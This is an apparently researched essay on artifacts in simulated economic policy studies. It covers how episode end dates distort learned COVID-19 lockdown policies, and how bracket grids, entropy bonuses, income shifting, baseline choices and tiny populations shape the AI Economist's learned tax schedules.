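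The example assumes that people don't change their behavior when infections rise. *Economics and Epidemics* (Bognanni, Hanley and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model in which they do, using daily data from about 1,000 US counties. If people stay at home when the risk is high, the epidemic spreads slowly and takes about three years to reach herd immunity. Even so, a severe two-month lockdown cuts output by about half, and infections surge back within a few months of reopening unless the lockdown eradicates the virus, in which case normal life resumes within four months.

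The end date also distorts decisions near the end of an episode. People infected in the last two weeks mostly die or recover after the simulation stops. A governor who reopens just before the end is rewarded for the extra output but not penalized for most of the resulting deaths. Unemployment can outlast the closure that caused it, so the simulation can also undercount the harm of a late closure. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly deaths and job losses follow a change in the rules.

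### Is the Salesforce simulation exposed?

The simulated vaccination campaign runs for 244 days before the episode ends, long enough to immunize 73 percent of the population at 3,000 people per million per day. Suppose that 10 percent had already been infected by January 2021, that all doses go to susceptible people, and that the normal reproduction number is 3. The susceptible share then falls below one-third around 21 July, about eight weeks before the last day, and ends at about 17 percent. Even with no restrictions or vaccination after the last day, each person infected on that day leads to only about one more infection in total.

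Deaths after the last day are therefore probably few in this simulation, and a strict policy held until vaccination prevents most of the deaths it is credited with preventing. Still, because of the four-week delay, nothing a governor does after mid-August 2021 can change the number of infections within the episode, so full reopening gives the best score. It is also close to the right choice under these assumptions, because the population has already reached herd immunity.

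This depends on the disease being no more contagious than assumed. With a reproduction number of 5, the population would reach herd immunity only 11 days before the end, and each person infected on the last day would lead to about six more infections. In the real epidemic, new variants spread faster and immunity faded. The US had recorded about 660,000 COVID-19 deaths by mid-September 2021, and the total later passed 1.1 million. Running the simulation for longer would not have revealed the later deaths, because its disease model has no variants and treats immunity as permanent.

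The published robustness tests vary the calibration, mainly the infection rate, and Trott and colleagues do not appear to have tried other end dates. Changing the infection rate tests the effect of the end date indirectly, since a faster epidemic needs more vaccination before it dies out. But the dates when the vaccine arrives and the episode ends stay fixed.

The fixed vaccination date also makes one of the main findings harder to interpret. Vaccination starts on the same day and proceeds at the same pace in every episode, so the vaccinated share closely tracks the date. A policy that relaxes restrictions as vaccination rises may have learned that immunity makes reopening safe, or only that reopening increases reward after about day 450. Rerunning the trained policies with the vaccine arriving three months earlier or later would distinguish the two, because a policy that had learned about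 immunity would shift its reopening by about three months.

The simulation's end date distorts the count of debt less than the count of deaths. Trott and colleagues charge each subsidy in full, plus 3 percent interest, on the day the government pays it, so a $1,000 subsidy counts as $1,030. The planner therefore has no reason to pay out more as the end approaches. If the simulation counted only the interest paid by day 540, $1,000 borrowed on the first day at 3 percent a year would appear to cost about $44.

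A child who misses months of school may earn less decades later, but the economic score counts only current output and subsidies. Capturing this loss directly would require episodes that last decades and a model of education. The practical solution is to subtract an estimate of the future loss from the score for each day that schools are closed, as the simulation already does for debt.

### Charging for what is left on the last day

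Ketcheson shows how to include later infections without simulating them. Once restrictions end, the quantity x·e^(−σ₀(x + y)) stays constant for the rest of the epidemic. The infected share eventually reaches zero, so the final susceptible share, x∞, must satisfy

x∞ = x·e^(−σ₀(x + y − x∞))

where x and y are the values on the last day of restrictions. In the example, the strictest policy ends the year with x = 0.970 and y = 0.0005, and the formula gives x∞ = 0.064. About 906,000 of the million people will therefore catch the disease later, and 5,440 of these and the remaining infected will die. A penalty for those deaths in the planner's final reward, known as a terminal cost, would make the strictest policy look about as bad as it is.

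A terminal cost also changes when restrictions are worthwhile. Ketcheson finds that the effect of restrictions on x∞, the share of people who are never infected, is proportional at any moment to the number of people then infected. If restrictions cost nothing and can last only for a limited time, the best plan is to wait and then apply the strictest possible rules until the time runs out. Bliman and Duprez calculated the best timing using French data from spring 2020. Without a lockdown, 6.7 percent of people escape infection. A lockdown as strict as the real French one, but starting in mid-May instead of mid-March, raises this to 22 percent if it lasts 30 days and 33 percent if it lasts 90.

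That plan would have been disastrous in practice, as Bliman and Duprez point out, because almost 30 percent of the population would have been infected at once, far more than hospitals could treat. The terminal cost must therefore be added to a score that already counts deaths from overcrowded hospitals and the cost of restrictions.

It must also allow for a vaccine. Suppose a vaccine either protects everyone just after day 365 or never arrives. In the example, the strictest policy then has fewer expected deaths than the 45 percent reduction if the chance of a vaccine is above about 30 percent. Bognanni and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a much richer model, in which restrictions barely improve on leaving people to protect themselves if no vaccine ever comes, but help considerably if one arrives within two years.

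A modeler can make the end date random. In *A simple planning problem for COVID-19 lockdown* (2022), a vaccine and a cure arrive together at a random time and stop the epidemic at once. The planner ignores everything after that time, which is reasonable because no more infections occur. *Optimal Epidemic Control in Equilibrium with Imperfect Testing and Enforcement* (2021) varies the expected wait for a vaccine from three months to 100 years. The benefit of the best lockdown over people's own precautions shrinks as the wait grows to about one year and then increases again, so a result for one expected wait may not hold for others.

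Another remedy, for reinforcement learning, is to hide both the date and the end-of-episode signal from the learner, so that it bootstraps at the last step instead of treating that step as the end of the epidemic. *EpidemiOptim* (Colas, Rouillon and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for training lockdown policies, recommends this. In its own case study, however, the learner still receives the total deaths and economic losses so far, which can serve as a rough clock, like the total coins in Gather-Trade-Build. The remedy also doesn't work for evolutionary algorithms, which compare policies by their total score over a whole episode and so need a terminal cost or a longer run.

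The simplest way to check a finished policy is to lift all restrictions on the last day, let the disease and any vaccination continue until infections die out, and add the later deaths to the score. *Minimizing the Epidemic Final Size while Containing the Infected Peak Prevalence* (2021) shows the kind of rebound this check can reveal. One of its control strategies kept infections below the chosen limit but left too many people susceptible, and a second wave appeared within the 270-day simulation.

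Researchers should also report results for several end dates, because the choice between policies can change with the end date. When Bognanni and colleagues compare deaths and output after one month, fewer deaths always mean less output. After one year, a strict early lockdown can reduce deaths and raise output if eradication is possible. *Mortality containment vs. economics opening* (2020) stops after 15 months because it assumes treatments will have improved by then, and it proposes a longer period as an easy sensitivity test. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (2025) still trains its policies on a fixed horizon of 300 days.

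Reporting several end dates would also make it harder to choose one that favors a particular policy. Business for Social Responsibility, which assessed the ethical risks of the Salesforce project, warned that officials could adjust a simulation's parameters until it produced the outcome they wanted. In the example above, the strictest policy is the best of the three on deaths if the simulation ends on day 365, but one of the two worst if it ends on day 730.

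Most research groups should have enough computing power to retrain the 52 agents with end dates of 400, 540 and 720 days, and with earlier and later vaccines. *Enabling High Data Throughput Reinforcement Learning on GPUs* (2024) uses the Salesforce simulation as a speed test and runs about 1,000 copies in parallel on a single graphics processor, with almost no loss of efficiency.

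## Seven tax brackets and rates in steps of 5 percent

The designers of a tax simulation choose which tax schedules the planner can set. In the AI Economist, six cutoffs divide a year's income into seven brackets, and the planner picks a marginal rate for each bracket from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5 percentage points. With 21 possible rates per bracket, it can choose from 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, schedules each tax year.

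Zheng and colleagues took the cutoffs from the US federal income tax for single filers and converted them at 1 coin per $1,000, which gives 9.7, 39.475, 84.2, 160.725, 204.1 and 510.3 coins. Every tax system in their comparisons uses these cutoffs, and the planner can't move them. The 5-point steps apply only to the learned planner, which can also leave a bracket's rate unchanged from the year before. The Saez tax can have any rate, such as 13.7 percent. Zheng and colleagues describe their learned taxes as approximately optimal for this design space, a claim that doesn't extend beyond it.

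The 5-point steps probably reduce welfare only slightly, because welfare changes slowly near the best rate. Suppose the government only wants revenue, and people's incomes shrink in proportion to the share they keep after tax. Revenue at tax rate t is then proportional to t(1 − t), which peaks at 50 percent. A planner that misses the peak by 2.5 points, the largest error the steps allow, loses 0.25 percent of the revenue. If incomes respond three times as strongly, it loses about 0.7 percent. The steps also restrict only the planner, so they can't explain its lead over the Saez tax.

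The bracket cutoffs matter more because they determine how many people each rate affects, and because taxpayers observe the schedule and can plan their incomes around the cutoffs.

### A test with a known answer

The best evidence that the planner can search this grid is its match with the Saez tax in the one-step economy of 100 taxpayers. There, a taxpayer with skill ν, which is an hourly wage, earns ν × l from an amount of labor l. After the tax and the rebate, the taxpayer's utility is

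u = after-tax income − c × l^δ

where c and δ are constants. The 2021 preprint of *The AI Economist* sets δ to 3.5, so each extra hour costs more than the one before.

A taxpayer keeps working until the disutility of the next hour equals the after-tax income from it, which happens when ν(1 − τ) = c × δ × l^(δ−1) at a marginal rate τ. Labor is therefore proportional to (1 − τ) raised to the power 1/(δ − 1), or 0.4. This exponent is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep rises by 1 percent. The Saez formula uses this elasticity, which here can be calculated directly from δ.

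Zheng and colleagues chose the elasticity for their Saez tax by trying a range of values and keeping the one that gave the highest welfare. Fixing the value in advance would have made a cleaner test. But they selected it for welfare rather than for similarity to the learned schedule, so the agreement between the two schedules is still informative. They ran five random seeds, and the free market and the US federal schedule did substantially worse than either the Saez tax or the learned schedule.

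A match with a known answer shows that the parts of the system work together. A mistake in the reward, the tax collection or the rebate would probably have made some other schedule score best, and the planner would have learned that one instead. The match also shows that training can find a good schedule among 1.8 billion without knowing the formula.

The test cannot expose artifacts that depend on features the one-step economy lacks, such as trade, a map or a second year into which people could move income. One labor decision is also much easier to learn than 1,000 steps of gathering, trading and building.

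Both schedules use the same cutoffs, so any distortion the cutoffs cause affects the planner and the Saez tax alike and does not show up in the comparison. With five seeds, the lack of a significant difference rules out only fairly large differences.

### Rates that nobody pays

In Gather-Trade-Build, four taxpayers report ten incomes each per episode, which leaves some brackets nearly empty. If nobody earns more than 510.3 coins in a year, the top rate raises no revenue, though it may still deter people from earning more than that. If they would have stayed below the threshold anyway, the planner gets the same reward whether it sets the top rate at 0 or 100 percent.

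The learning algorithm then has nothing to go on in that bracket, because the reward goes up and down only with the other six rates and the taxpayers' own random choices. The remaining steady influence is the entropy bonus, the planner's reward for keeping its choices random. Entropy is

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the probability of each option. It is largest when all options are equally likely, and for 21 rates the maximum is ln 21, or about 3.04. Rates drawn with equal probability from 0 to 100 percent average 50 percent. In an empty bracket the bonus therefore pulls the average rate toward 50 percent, and a chart of average rates would show it as if the planner had chosen it.

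The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* weights the planner's bonus at 0.1, four times the taxpayers' 0.025, and the 2021 preprint raises the planner's weight to 0.125. In the later version, the bonus is strongest early in training, and the planner starts to optimize at around 30 million steps. When Zheng and colleagues weakened the bonus too quickly, the planner failed to improve.

The most skilled taxpayer might learn to stay out of the top bracket during this early phase, while the bracket's rate is random. The planner would later have too few high incomes to learn a better rate from. Nobody has tested this.

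The published results give some indication of which rates applied to actual incomes. The learned rates in the table below are those that Zheng and colleagues describe for four taxpayers in the later version. The last column is calculated from the 2020 payoff of 22.2 coins per house for the most skilled taxpayer, assuming that materials cost nothing that year.

| Bracket (coins) | US federal rate | Learned rate | Houses per year to enter the bracket |
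|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9.7 | 10% | rose during training | 1 |
| 9.7 to 39.5 | 12% | among the lowest | 1 |
| 39.5 to 84.2 | 22% | among the highest | 2 |
| 84.2 to 160.7 | 24% | among the highest | 4 |
| 160.7 to 204.1 | 32% | among the lowest | 8 |
| 204.1 to 510.3 | 35% | among the lowest | 10 |
| above 510.3 | 37% | low, but not the lowest | 23 |

The first rate is well supported. Building a single house earns at least 10 coins, more than the whole first bracket, so almost everyone with any income pays this rate on 9.7 coins. The tax therefore works like a fixed fee, which raises money without reducing the incentive to build another house, so a planner has a sound economic reason to raise the rate.

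The rates above 204 coins depend on one taxpayer, because only the most skilled one earns that much. Zheng and colleagues analyzed 16,000 incomes, of which this taxpayer accounts for 4,000. Compared with the other tax systems, the learned taxes led to at least 64 percent more incomes between 204 and 510 coins and 92 percent fewer in the top bracket. There was therefore a fair amount of evidence for setting the 204-to-510 rate, but very little for the top rate. Even when someone earns 530 coins, raising the top rate from 0 to 100 percent adds only 20 coins to their tax.

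In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues reported that the planner set a higher top rate than both the Saez tax and the US federal schedule, whose top rate is 37 percent. Drift toward 50 percent in an empty top bracket could produce the same result. The later version gives some evidence against a strong drift, because its planner kept rates low during training in all but the first, third and fourth brackets. The high top rate of 2020 might therefore have been learned from reward, or it might have been a byproduct of the entropy bonus that disappeared under different training settings. Data on the incomes taxed at that rate in the 2020 runs would help to decide between the two.

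Close agreement between runs doesn't show that a bracket's rate has an effect. Within one setting, the median distance of 0.15 between two learned schedules corresponds to a typical difference of about 6 points per bracket. But a planner that draws its top rate at random every year also averages about 50 percent in every run. The variation from year to year is more informative. Rates drawn evenly from the list have a standard deviation of about 30 points, so if a bracket's yearly rates vary that much, the planner is probably choosing them at random.

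Counting the incomes that end in a bracket also misses part of the rate's effect. The rate raises revenue from everyone who earns more than the bracket's lower edge, but it discourages work only for people whose income ends inside the bracket, because only they would pay it on their next coin. The first bracket, for example, could contain few final incomes and still raise money from everyone.

### Rich years and poor years

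Taxpayers can also exploit the cutoffs. In an example episode from the 2020 version, the most skilled taxpayer alternates between high-income and low-income years and pays less tax than it would if it earned the same total evenly. Zheng and colleagues later found such savings across all the episodes they analyzed. They call this tax gaming rather than evasion because taxpayers in the simulation cannot hide income.

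The saving comes from marginal rates that fall as income rises. Suppose the rate is 50 percent up to 160 coins and 10 percent above. Someone who earns 200 coins a year pays 80 on the first 160 and 4 on the rest, or 168 over two years. Someone who earns nothing in one year and 400 coins in the next pays 80 plus 24, or 104. The second person saves 64 coins because they pay the 50 percent rate on 160 coins in only one of the two years.

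With four taxpayers, a 64-coin drop in revenue lowers each person's rebate by 16 coins, so the alternating taxpayer gains 48 and the other three lose 16 each.

Under the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income, alternating between low and high incomes raises an agent's total tax. With the simulation's cutoffs, an agent that earns 200 coins in each of two years owes about 91 coins, while one that earns 0 and then 400 owes about 115. Zheng and colleagues saw no gaming under the federal schedule, but did under the Saez tax and the learned taxes, which have lower rates at high incomes.

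#### Why shifting costs so little

Utility depends on accumulated coins, so it doesn't matter whether 400 coins arrive in one year or two, except that later rewards are discounted. A taxpayer can avoid that discount by taking the high-income year first. Nobody has to buy food or pay rent, so a year without income causes no hardship.

Agents can shift labor between years just as freely, because two years' work reduces utility by the same amount whether it is done in one year or spread over two. In the one-step economy, the utility lost to labor rises with the 3.5th power of labor. If that formula applied to each tax year, doing two years' work in one year would reduce utility by 11.3 times as much as a normal year's work, compared with 2 times for two normal years.

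Taxpayers can also buy wood and stone in a poor year and build in a rich one. The tax rules discourage this slightly, because buying materials can make the poor year's income negative, and a negative income is taxed at zero without reducing later taxes. In the example above, someone who spends 100 coins on materials in the poor year still pays tax on the full 400 coins in the rich one. At a marginal rate of 10 percent, the lost deduction costs 10 coins, far less than the 64 saved.

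#### Timing and bunching in the real world

Real people also move income between years. Austan Goolsbee, in *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?* (2000), studied the pay of several thousand US corporate executives around the tax increase of 1993. Their taxable income fell sharply, almost entirely because they changed when they were paid. The short-run elasticity of taxable income was above 1, but after a year it was at most 0.4 and probably closer to zero.

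In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010), Emmanuel Saez searched US tax returns for people who stop earning just below an income at which their tax rate rises. He found clear bunching at the first such point of a tax credit for low earners, but only among the self-employed. He also found some bunching at the income where people start to owe income tax, and none at the other bracket edges.

Income shifting is therefore a real response, and a planner that accounts for it has learned something about economics. The artifact is how easy shifting is in the simulation. Executives can often choose when to exercise stock options, but most employees receive a monthly salary and need it to live on. Simulated taxpayers can all time their income almost freely, so the simulation probably exaggerates the revenue lost under falling rates.

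It may also exaggerate the appeal of such rates. The learned schedule has low rates between 160 and 510 coins, where a high-income year would fall, and incomes between 204 and 510 coins are much more common under it than under the other taxes. Zheng and colleagues found that the learned taxes lose more revenue as gaming increases but still collect the most overall. The low rates could work like a quantity discount, encouraging the best builder to buy many materials and build many houses in a few years. If real builders couldn't concentrate their work that way, the same rates might reduce revenue without encouraging much extra work.

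The planner's own randomness may add to the pattern. When rates vary from year to year, agents have reason to work more in years when rates are low. Randomness cannot be the only cause, because agents also game the Saez tax, whose rates come from thousands of past incomes and should change slowly.

Bunching is likely too, although the published results don't show it. In the learned schedule, the rate jumps at 39.5 coins from one of the lowest to one of the highest. Taxpayers observe the rate on their next coin, and someone who sells wood for a few coins at a time could stop close to that threshold. The best builder has less control, because the bracket from 160.7 to 204.1 coins is narrower than the income from two of that builder's houses. Zheng and colleagues counted incomes per bracket, but a histogram in steps of 1 coin would show whether they pile up just below 39.5.

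### The Saez tax is a numerical method too

The planner's gains are always relative to something, usually the Saez tax, so an artifact can also come from how researchers implement the baseline. The Saez formula for the marginal rate at income z is

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) × e)

a(z) = z × f(z) / (1 − F(z))

Here f(z) is the density of incomes at z and F(z) is the share of incomes below it, so a(z) is large when many people earn about z and few earn more. G(z) is the average value that society places on an extra coin for people earning more than z, relative to the average for everyone, and e is the elasticity from the one-step economy.

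*LLM Economist* derives the formula by considering a small tax increase on a narrow band of income around z. Everyone above the band pays a little more, and the money goes into the rebate. Each coin moved this way gains 1 − G(z) in social value, because a coin in the rebate counts 1 on average and a coin taken from the people above counts G(z). The people inside the band respond by earning less, and the government loses the tax on the income they give up. The rate is best when the gain equals the loss, which gives

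τ / (1 − τ) = (1 − G) / (a × e)

Rearranging this gives the formula above. The derivation assumes that the higher rate affects only the incomes inside the band, and that the population is so large that nobody's tax noticeably changes their own rebate. Neither assumption is true for four taxpayers who trade with each other.

#### Incomes in bins

To apply the formula, Zheng and colleagues sort recent simulated incomes into bins, calculate a rate for each bin and average those rates across each tax bracket. This reduces a smooth formula to seven rates, which depend on the choice of bins and bracket cutoffs.

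The top bracket's rate is especially sensitive to the incomes in it, because there a = m / (m − 510), where m is the bracket's average income. With G at 0.25 and e at 3, an average of 600 coins makes a 6.7 and the rate about 4 percent. An average of 530 coins makes a 26.5 and the rate about 1 percent. A few incomes just over 510 coins can therefore push the top rate almost to zero, in line with a theorem about the highest earner that depends on the number of taxpayers. Zheng and colleagues attribute the falling rates of their Saez tax to the shape of the incomes, which follow a Pareto distribution with its upper tail cut off. The cap on skill, another simulation setting, thus determines much of the baseline's schedule.

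#### An elasticity of 0.87 or 3

The formula also needs a value for the elasticity e. In the later version, Zheng and colleagues first estimated it by training taxpayers under flat taxes at different rates and comparing total income with the share people kept, which gave about 0.87. They then tried a range of values in the formula, with three seeds for each, and found that about 3 gave the highest welfare on both scores. They also tried to estimate a separate elasticity for each income level, but the estimates were so noisy that they made training unstable.

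With G at 0.5 and a at 1.5, choosing an elasticity of 3 instead of 0.87 lowers the rate from 28 percent to 10 percent.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the formula omitting the income that poorer taxpayers lose when the best builder's rate rises. A higher elasticity partly compensates for this by lowering the rates. This explanation is reasonable, but the tuned value can also compensate for anything else the formula gets wrong here, including income shifting, the rebate each person gets from their own tax and the averaging over bins.

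An elasticity of 3 is implausible as a description of behavior. It would mean that a flat tax of 50 percent reduces total income by 88 percent, while an elasticity of 0.87 implies a fall of 45 percent. The elasticity makes more sense as a parameter that sets the general level of taxation. Because this is the only parameter to adjust, the Saez tax can't correct an error in one bracket without changing the rates in all the others.

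#### A formula with a different goal

The Saez tax also has a different objective from the planner's in the headline comparison. The Saez formula maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, and Zheng and colleagues set the weights proportional to one over income. They reward the planner for equality times productivity. In the 2020 version, they acknowledge that the Saez framework does not explicitly optimize that product, though they found that their weights tend to improve it.

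The later results suggest that the Saez tax is a weaker baseline when the score is equality times productivity. The Saez tax always beat the US federal schedule on the weighted sum of utilities, but the federal schedule often beat it on equality times productivity, especially with ten taxpayers, although nobody had tuned the federal rates to either score. The planner's lead over the Saez tax on equality times productivity was 12 percent with four taxpayers and 8.6 percent with ten, compared with 8 and 2 percent on the weighted sum of utilities. The two scores use different units, so these percentages are only roughly comparable, but some of the 12 percent probably arises because the Saez tax was built for another goal.

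Researchers could easily build a better matched baseline by calculating G from the rank weights in equality times productivity (2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0 for four taxpayers) and searching again for the best elasticity. The formula would then be optimized for nearly the same objective as the planner. A small mismatch would remain because the score ranks people by accumulated coins, while the formula uses yearly income.

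#### When a Saez schedule beats the planner

*LLM Economist* shows how much a planner's apparent gain can depend on the baseline. In its simulation, the planner and the 100 workers are all language models. With the seven US brackets, the planner raised welfare by 93 percent over the US federal schedule. Karten and colleagues then searched a grid of schedules near the planner's and kept the best one, which they call a perturbed Saez schedule. It raised welfare by 114 percent over the federal schedule, about 10 percent more welfare than the planner achieved.

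A second experiment used three brackets and workers with a standard utility function. The workers' responses to small changes in the planner's schedule gave an estimated elasticity for each bracket. Putting these elasticities into the Saez formula produced a schedule that again beat the planner's.

Both of these Saez schedules started from the planner's solution, and Karten and colleagues argue that the formula would not find the optimum without such a start. Their planner learns from text in its prompt, without the training that the AI Economist uses, so its shortfall doesn't show that Zheng and colleagues' planner is equally far from the best schedule. The result shows that a good search of nearby schedules can matter more than the choice between a formula and a learned planner. Zheng and colleagues searched over one number for the Saez tax and seven for the planner, so the planner's 12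 percent lead reflects its extra freedom as well as the method.

Comparing the trained planner with the best fixed schedule, found by direct search, would show how much the planner gains by reacting to the economy. If the best tax rates in Gather-Trade-Build are static, as Gasztowtt and colleagues concluded, seven well-chosen rates should do as well as the planner.

### Checks on the brackets and rates

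The simplest refinement test is to split each bracket in two. With 14 brackets, the planner can still set every schedule it could set before by charging the same rate in both halves, so the best achievable welfare cannot fall. If measured welfare falls, the planner has had trouble learning. If it rises noticeably, the original cutoffs were limiting welfare, and the old schedule was partly a result of where they lay. The Saez tax needs the finer brackets too for a fair comparison.

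The entropy bonus needs adjusting when the rate steps are finer. With steps of 1 point there are 101 rates, and the maximum entropy rises from 3.04 to 4.62. At the same coefficient, the bonus rewards random behavior more strongly, and that alone could change the tax schedule. Researchers can lower the coefficient in proportion or compare several coefficients at each step size.

Moving the cutoffs tests whether a pattern comes from the incomes or from the bracket grid. The learned rates peak between 39.5 and 160.7 coins. Both are bracket edges, because each bracket has one rate and the rate can change only at an edge. If all the cutoffs moved up by 20 percent, the peak could start at 47.4 coins simply because there would no longer be an edge at 39.5. The test is therefore more informative with narrow brackets, where the planner can keep the peak close to its old position. Zheng and colleagues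 moved the cutoffs once, for human players who earned less than the simulated taxpayers, but they kept the rates the planner had already learned.

To test whether the rate on a nearly empty bracket matters, researchers can set it to 0 and then to 100 percent, keep the other rates fixed and let the taxpayers retrain each time. If neither incomes nor welfare change, the learned rate is meaningless and should not be read as advice about taxing the rich. If a rate of 0 brings people back into the bracket, the original rate was deterring them. Without retraining, the test could miss this effect, because taxpayers who have rarely earned that much may not know how to take advantage of the lower rate.

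The same method can test the occupied brackets. Raising or lowering one of the seven rates by 5 points gives 14 possible schedules, which require 140 taxpayer training runs at ten seeds each. If one of these schedules beats the learned one by more than the variation between seeds, the planner had not found even a local optimum, as happened in *LLM Economist*.

Researchers could measure the effect of easy income shifting by making taxpayers pay a living cost every year, or by letting the disutility of labor rise steeply within a year, as it does in the one-step economy. They could also tax the average of two years' income, which removes most of the reward for alternating between high and low income. If the low rates between 160 and 510 coins disappear when shifting becomes harder, they were a response to how easy it was.

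A published schedule should list the evidence for each rate beside it, including how many incomes ended in the bracket, how many passed through it, how much revenue it raised and how much the rate varied from year to year. Zheng and colleagues could have produced such a table for the four-taxpayer economy without any new training, because they already had 16,000 incomes and the rates that applied to them.

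## From four taxpayers to thousands

The 16,000 incomes behind the four-taxpayer schedule all came from the same four people, because the simulation gives them the same skills in every episode. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng and colleagues also ran Gather-Trade-Build with ten taxpayers. The planner's lead over the Saez tax fell from over 8 percent with four taxpayers to over 2 percent with ten on the utilitarian score, and from over 12 percent to 8.6 percent on equality times productivity. Both smaller leads are still statistically significant.

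The planner's lead over the Saez tax shrank by about three-quarters on the utilitarian score and by less than a third on equality times productivity. A likely reason is that the Saez tax was built for a goal closer to the utilitarian score, so the planner has an advantage on equality times productivity however many people there are.

The comparison doesn't isolate the number of taxpayers, however, because the grid also grew from 25 by 25 cells to 40 by 40. This kept the land per person almost constant, at 156 and 160 cells, but made trips across the map 60 percent longer. Each taxpayer sees an 11 by 11 window in both versions, which covers 19 percent of the small map and 8 percent of the large one. Zheng and colleagues trained both versions for a billion steps, although ten people who trade with one another are probably harder to tax well than four.

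Two population sizes are too few to establish a trend. A rough guess is that the lead has a constant part and a part proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of taxpayers. The utilitarian lead would then fall to zero at about 20 taxpayers, while the lead on equality times productivity would approach about 6 percent as N grows. Runs with 20 and 40 taxpayers would test this guess, but nobody appears to have published any.

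### Getting back part of your own tax

The lump-sum rebate weakens every tax in a small population, because each taxpayer gets back a share of what they paid. At the end of a tax year, taxpayer i's coins change by

ΔCᵢ = −T(zᵢ) + (1/N) × Σⱼ T(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the taxpayer's income that year and T(z) is the tax due on an income of z. One more coin earned at a marginal rate t adds t to the taxpayer's bill and t/N to their rebate, so the rate they really face is

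t − t/N = t × (1 − 1/N)

| Taxpayers | Effective rate when the announced rate is 50% | Highest possible effective rate | Announced rate needed for an effective 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 75% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 45% | 90% | 55.6% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 99% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 49.95% | 99.9% | 50.05% |

The rates learned with four taxpayers therefore look heavier than they are. A learned rate of 60 percent discourages work about as much as a rate of 45 percent would in a country of millions. This assumes that taxpayers learn to count on the rebate, which is likely because the rebate is part of the reward they train on.

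The rebate effect doesn't by itself inflate the planner's welfare score. Suppose the government instead shared each person's tax equally among the other N − 1 people, so that people faced the announced rate. Every taxpayer would end up with the same number of coins as under the original rule with all rates multiplied by N/(N − 1). A planner can therefore cancel the effect by announcing higher rates, as long as none would have to exceed 100 percent.

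The US federal schedule has no such adjustment. Its top rate of 37 percent acts like 27.8 percent with four taxpayers and 33.3 percent with ten, so the baseline changes with the population. The Saez tax is also affected, because its formula treats all the revenue lost when someone earns less as a loss to other people, although with four taxpayers that person bears a quarter of it. Correcting for this would raise the best rates, as would assuming a lower elasticity. Yet the elasticity that worked best was far above the measured one, so other effects must have outweighed this one.

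The one-step economy, where the planner matched the Saez tax, had 100 taxpayers. At that size, the rebate effect lowers a 50 percent rate by only half a percentage point. The planner beat the Saez tax only when Zheng and colleagues switched to four or ten taxpayers, while also adding a map, a market and ten tax years.

### An anonymous tax on four known people

The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* stresses that the learned schedule is "not personalized", since every taxpayer faces the same rates and brackets. With only four taxpayers, however, a shared schedule can still amount to a personal tax.

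Suppose the four taxpayers earn 30, 50, 90 and 250 coins a year. Only the richest earns enough to reach the fifth bracket, which runs from 160.7 to 204.1 coins. A 100 percent rate there would take 43 coins from that person without changing the tax on their next house. To avoid paying it, they would have to earn at least 89 coins less, which means building about four fewer houses. In a population of thousands, some people would have incomes inside that bracket, and a 100 percent rate would stop them from earning more. With only four taxpayers, a planner can set high rates in the wide gaps between incomes without discouraging much work.

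In theory, the ideal tax charges each person a fixed sum based on their skill, because nobody can reduce that sum by working less. Governments cannot observe skill, and the theory of income taxation that James Mirrlees founded is built on that limitation. The Gather-Trade-Build simulation follows this theory by keeping skill out of the planner's inputs. But the same skills return in each of about a million training episodes, so the planner can learn through its rewards which tax schedule suits these four people. It also observes each taxpayer's income from the previous year.

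Gasztowtt and colleagues' planner succeeded without observations. This fits the explanation, because a planner that has memorized how to tax the same four people doesn't need to observe them. But a static schedule could also be best for economic reasons, so the planner's success doesn't prove the explanation.

A direct test would keep four taxpayers but draw their skills anew from the same distribution for every episode. The planner would then need a schedule that works for many groups of four. If its lead over the Saez tax shrank, part of the original lead would have come from fitting the schedule to particular people. Zheng and colleagues expect individual taxation to need "robust debate" if anyone uses richer data to design it.

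### Why the top earner's rate should be zero

Efraim Sadka in 1976 and Jesús Seade in 1977 showed that if the government knows the highest income anyone will earn, the best marginal rate at that income is zero. Suppose the top earner makes 400 coins a year, faces a marginal rate of 35 percent, and could earn 20 more coins by building another house. After tax, the house would bring in 13 coins. If the top earner values the labor at 16 coins, they won't build it.

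Now suppose the government makes every coin above 400 tax-free. The builder builds the house, keeps all 20 coins and is better off by 4. The government collects the same tax on the first 400 coins as before, and nobody else earns enough to be affected. The change helps one person and hurts nobody, so a schedule with a positive rate at the very top can't have been the best one.

The Saez formula gives the same answer. As the start of the top bracket approaches the highest income, the parameter a in the formula grows without limit and the rate falls to zero.

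The theorem matters little for a real country because high incomes have a long tail. Economists often describe the tail with a Pareto distribution, in which the average income above any high threshold is a fixed multiple of that threshold. If the multiple is 3, a is 1.5 at every high threshold. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a weight G of 0.25, the formula gives a top rate of 50 percent at every high income. The zero rate applies only to the richest person, and the government doesn't know in advance who that will be or how much they will earn.

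In the four-taxpayer economy, the top earner is a builder who makes up a quarter of the population and has the same skill in every episode. The learned schedule sets low rates between 160.7 and 510.3 coins, and only this builder's incomes reach the upper part of that range. The low rates look like what the theorem predicts, but they also fit other explanations, such as shifting income between years, and nobody has tested which explanation is right.

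Adding taxpayers might not remove the pattern, because Zheng and colleagues cap skill. With thousands of taxpayers, some would have skill exactly at the cap, and the planner could still rely on nobody earning much more than that group. Testing the cap's influence would require raising both the cap and the population.

### One builder and the price of wood

When the best builder in the four-taxpayer economy buys less wood, there are few other buyers for what goes unsold. Economists call this a thin market.

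A buyer this large can gain by holding back, because buying less keeps the price low on everything they do buy. In a textbook model, this advantage shrinks quickly as the number of buyers grows. Suppose the price of a material rises in a straight line with the amount sold, and n equal buyers each allow for their own effect on the price. Together they buy n/(n + 1) of what they would buy if they ignored that effect. A single buyer therefore buys half as much, ten buyers buy 91 percent and 100 buyers buy 99 percent. The market in Gather-Trade-Build works differently, but the advantage should still depend strongly on there being only a handful of buyers.

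The tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins affects the two least skilled taxpayers through the price of materials, and this finding seems the least likely to hold with thousands of taxpayers.

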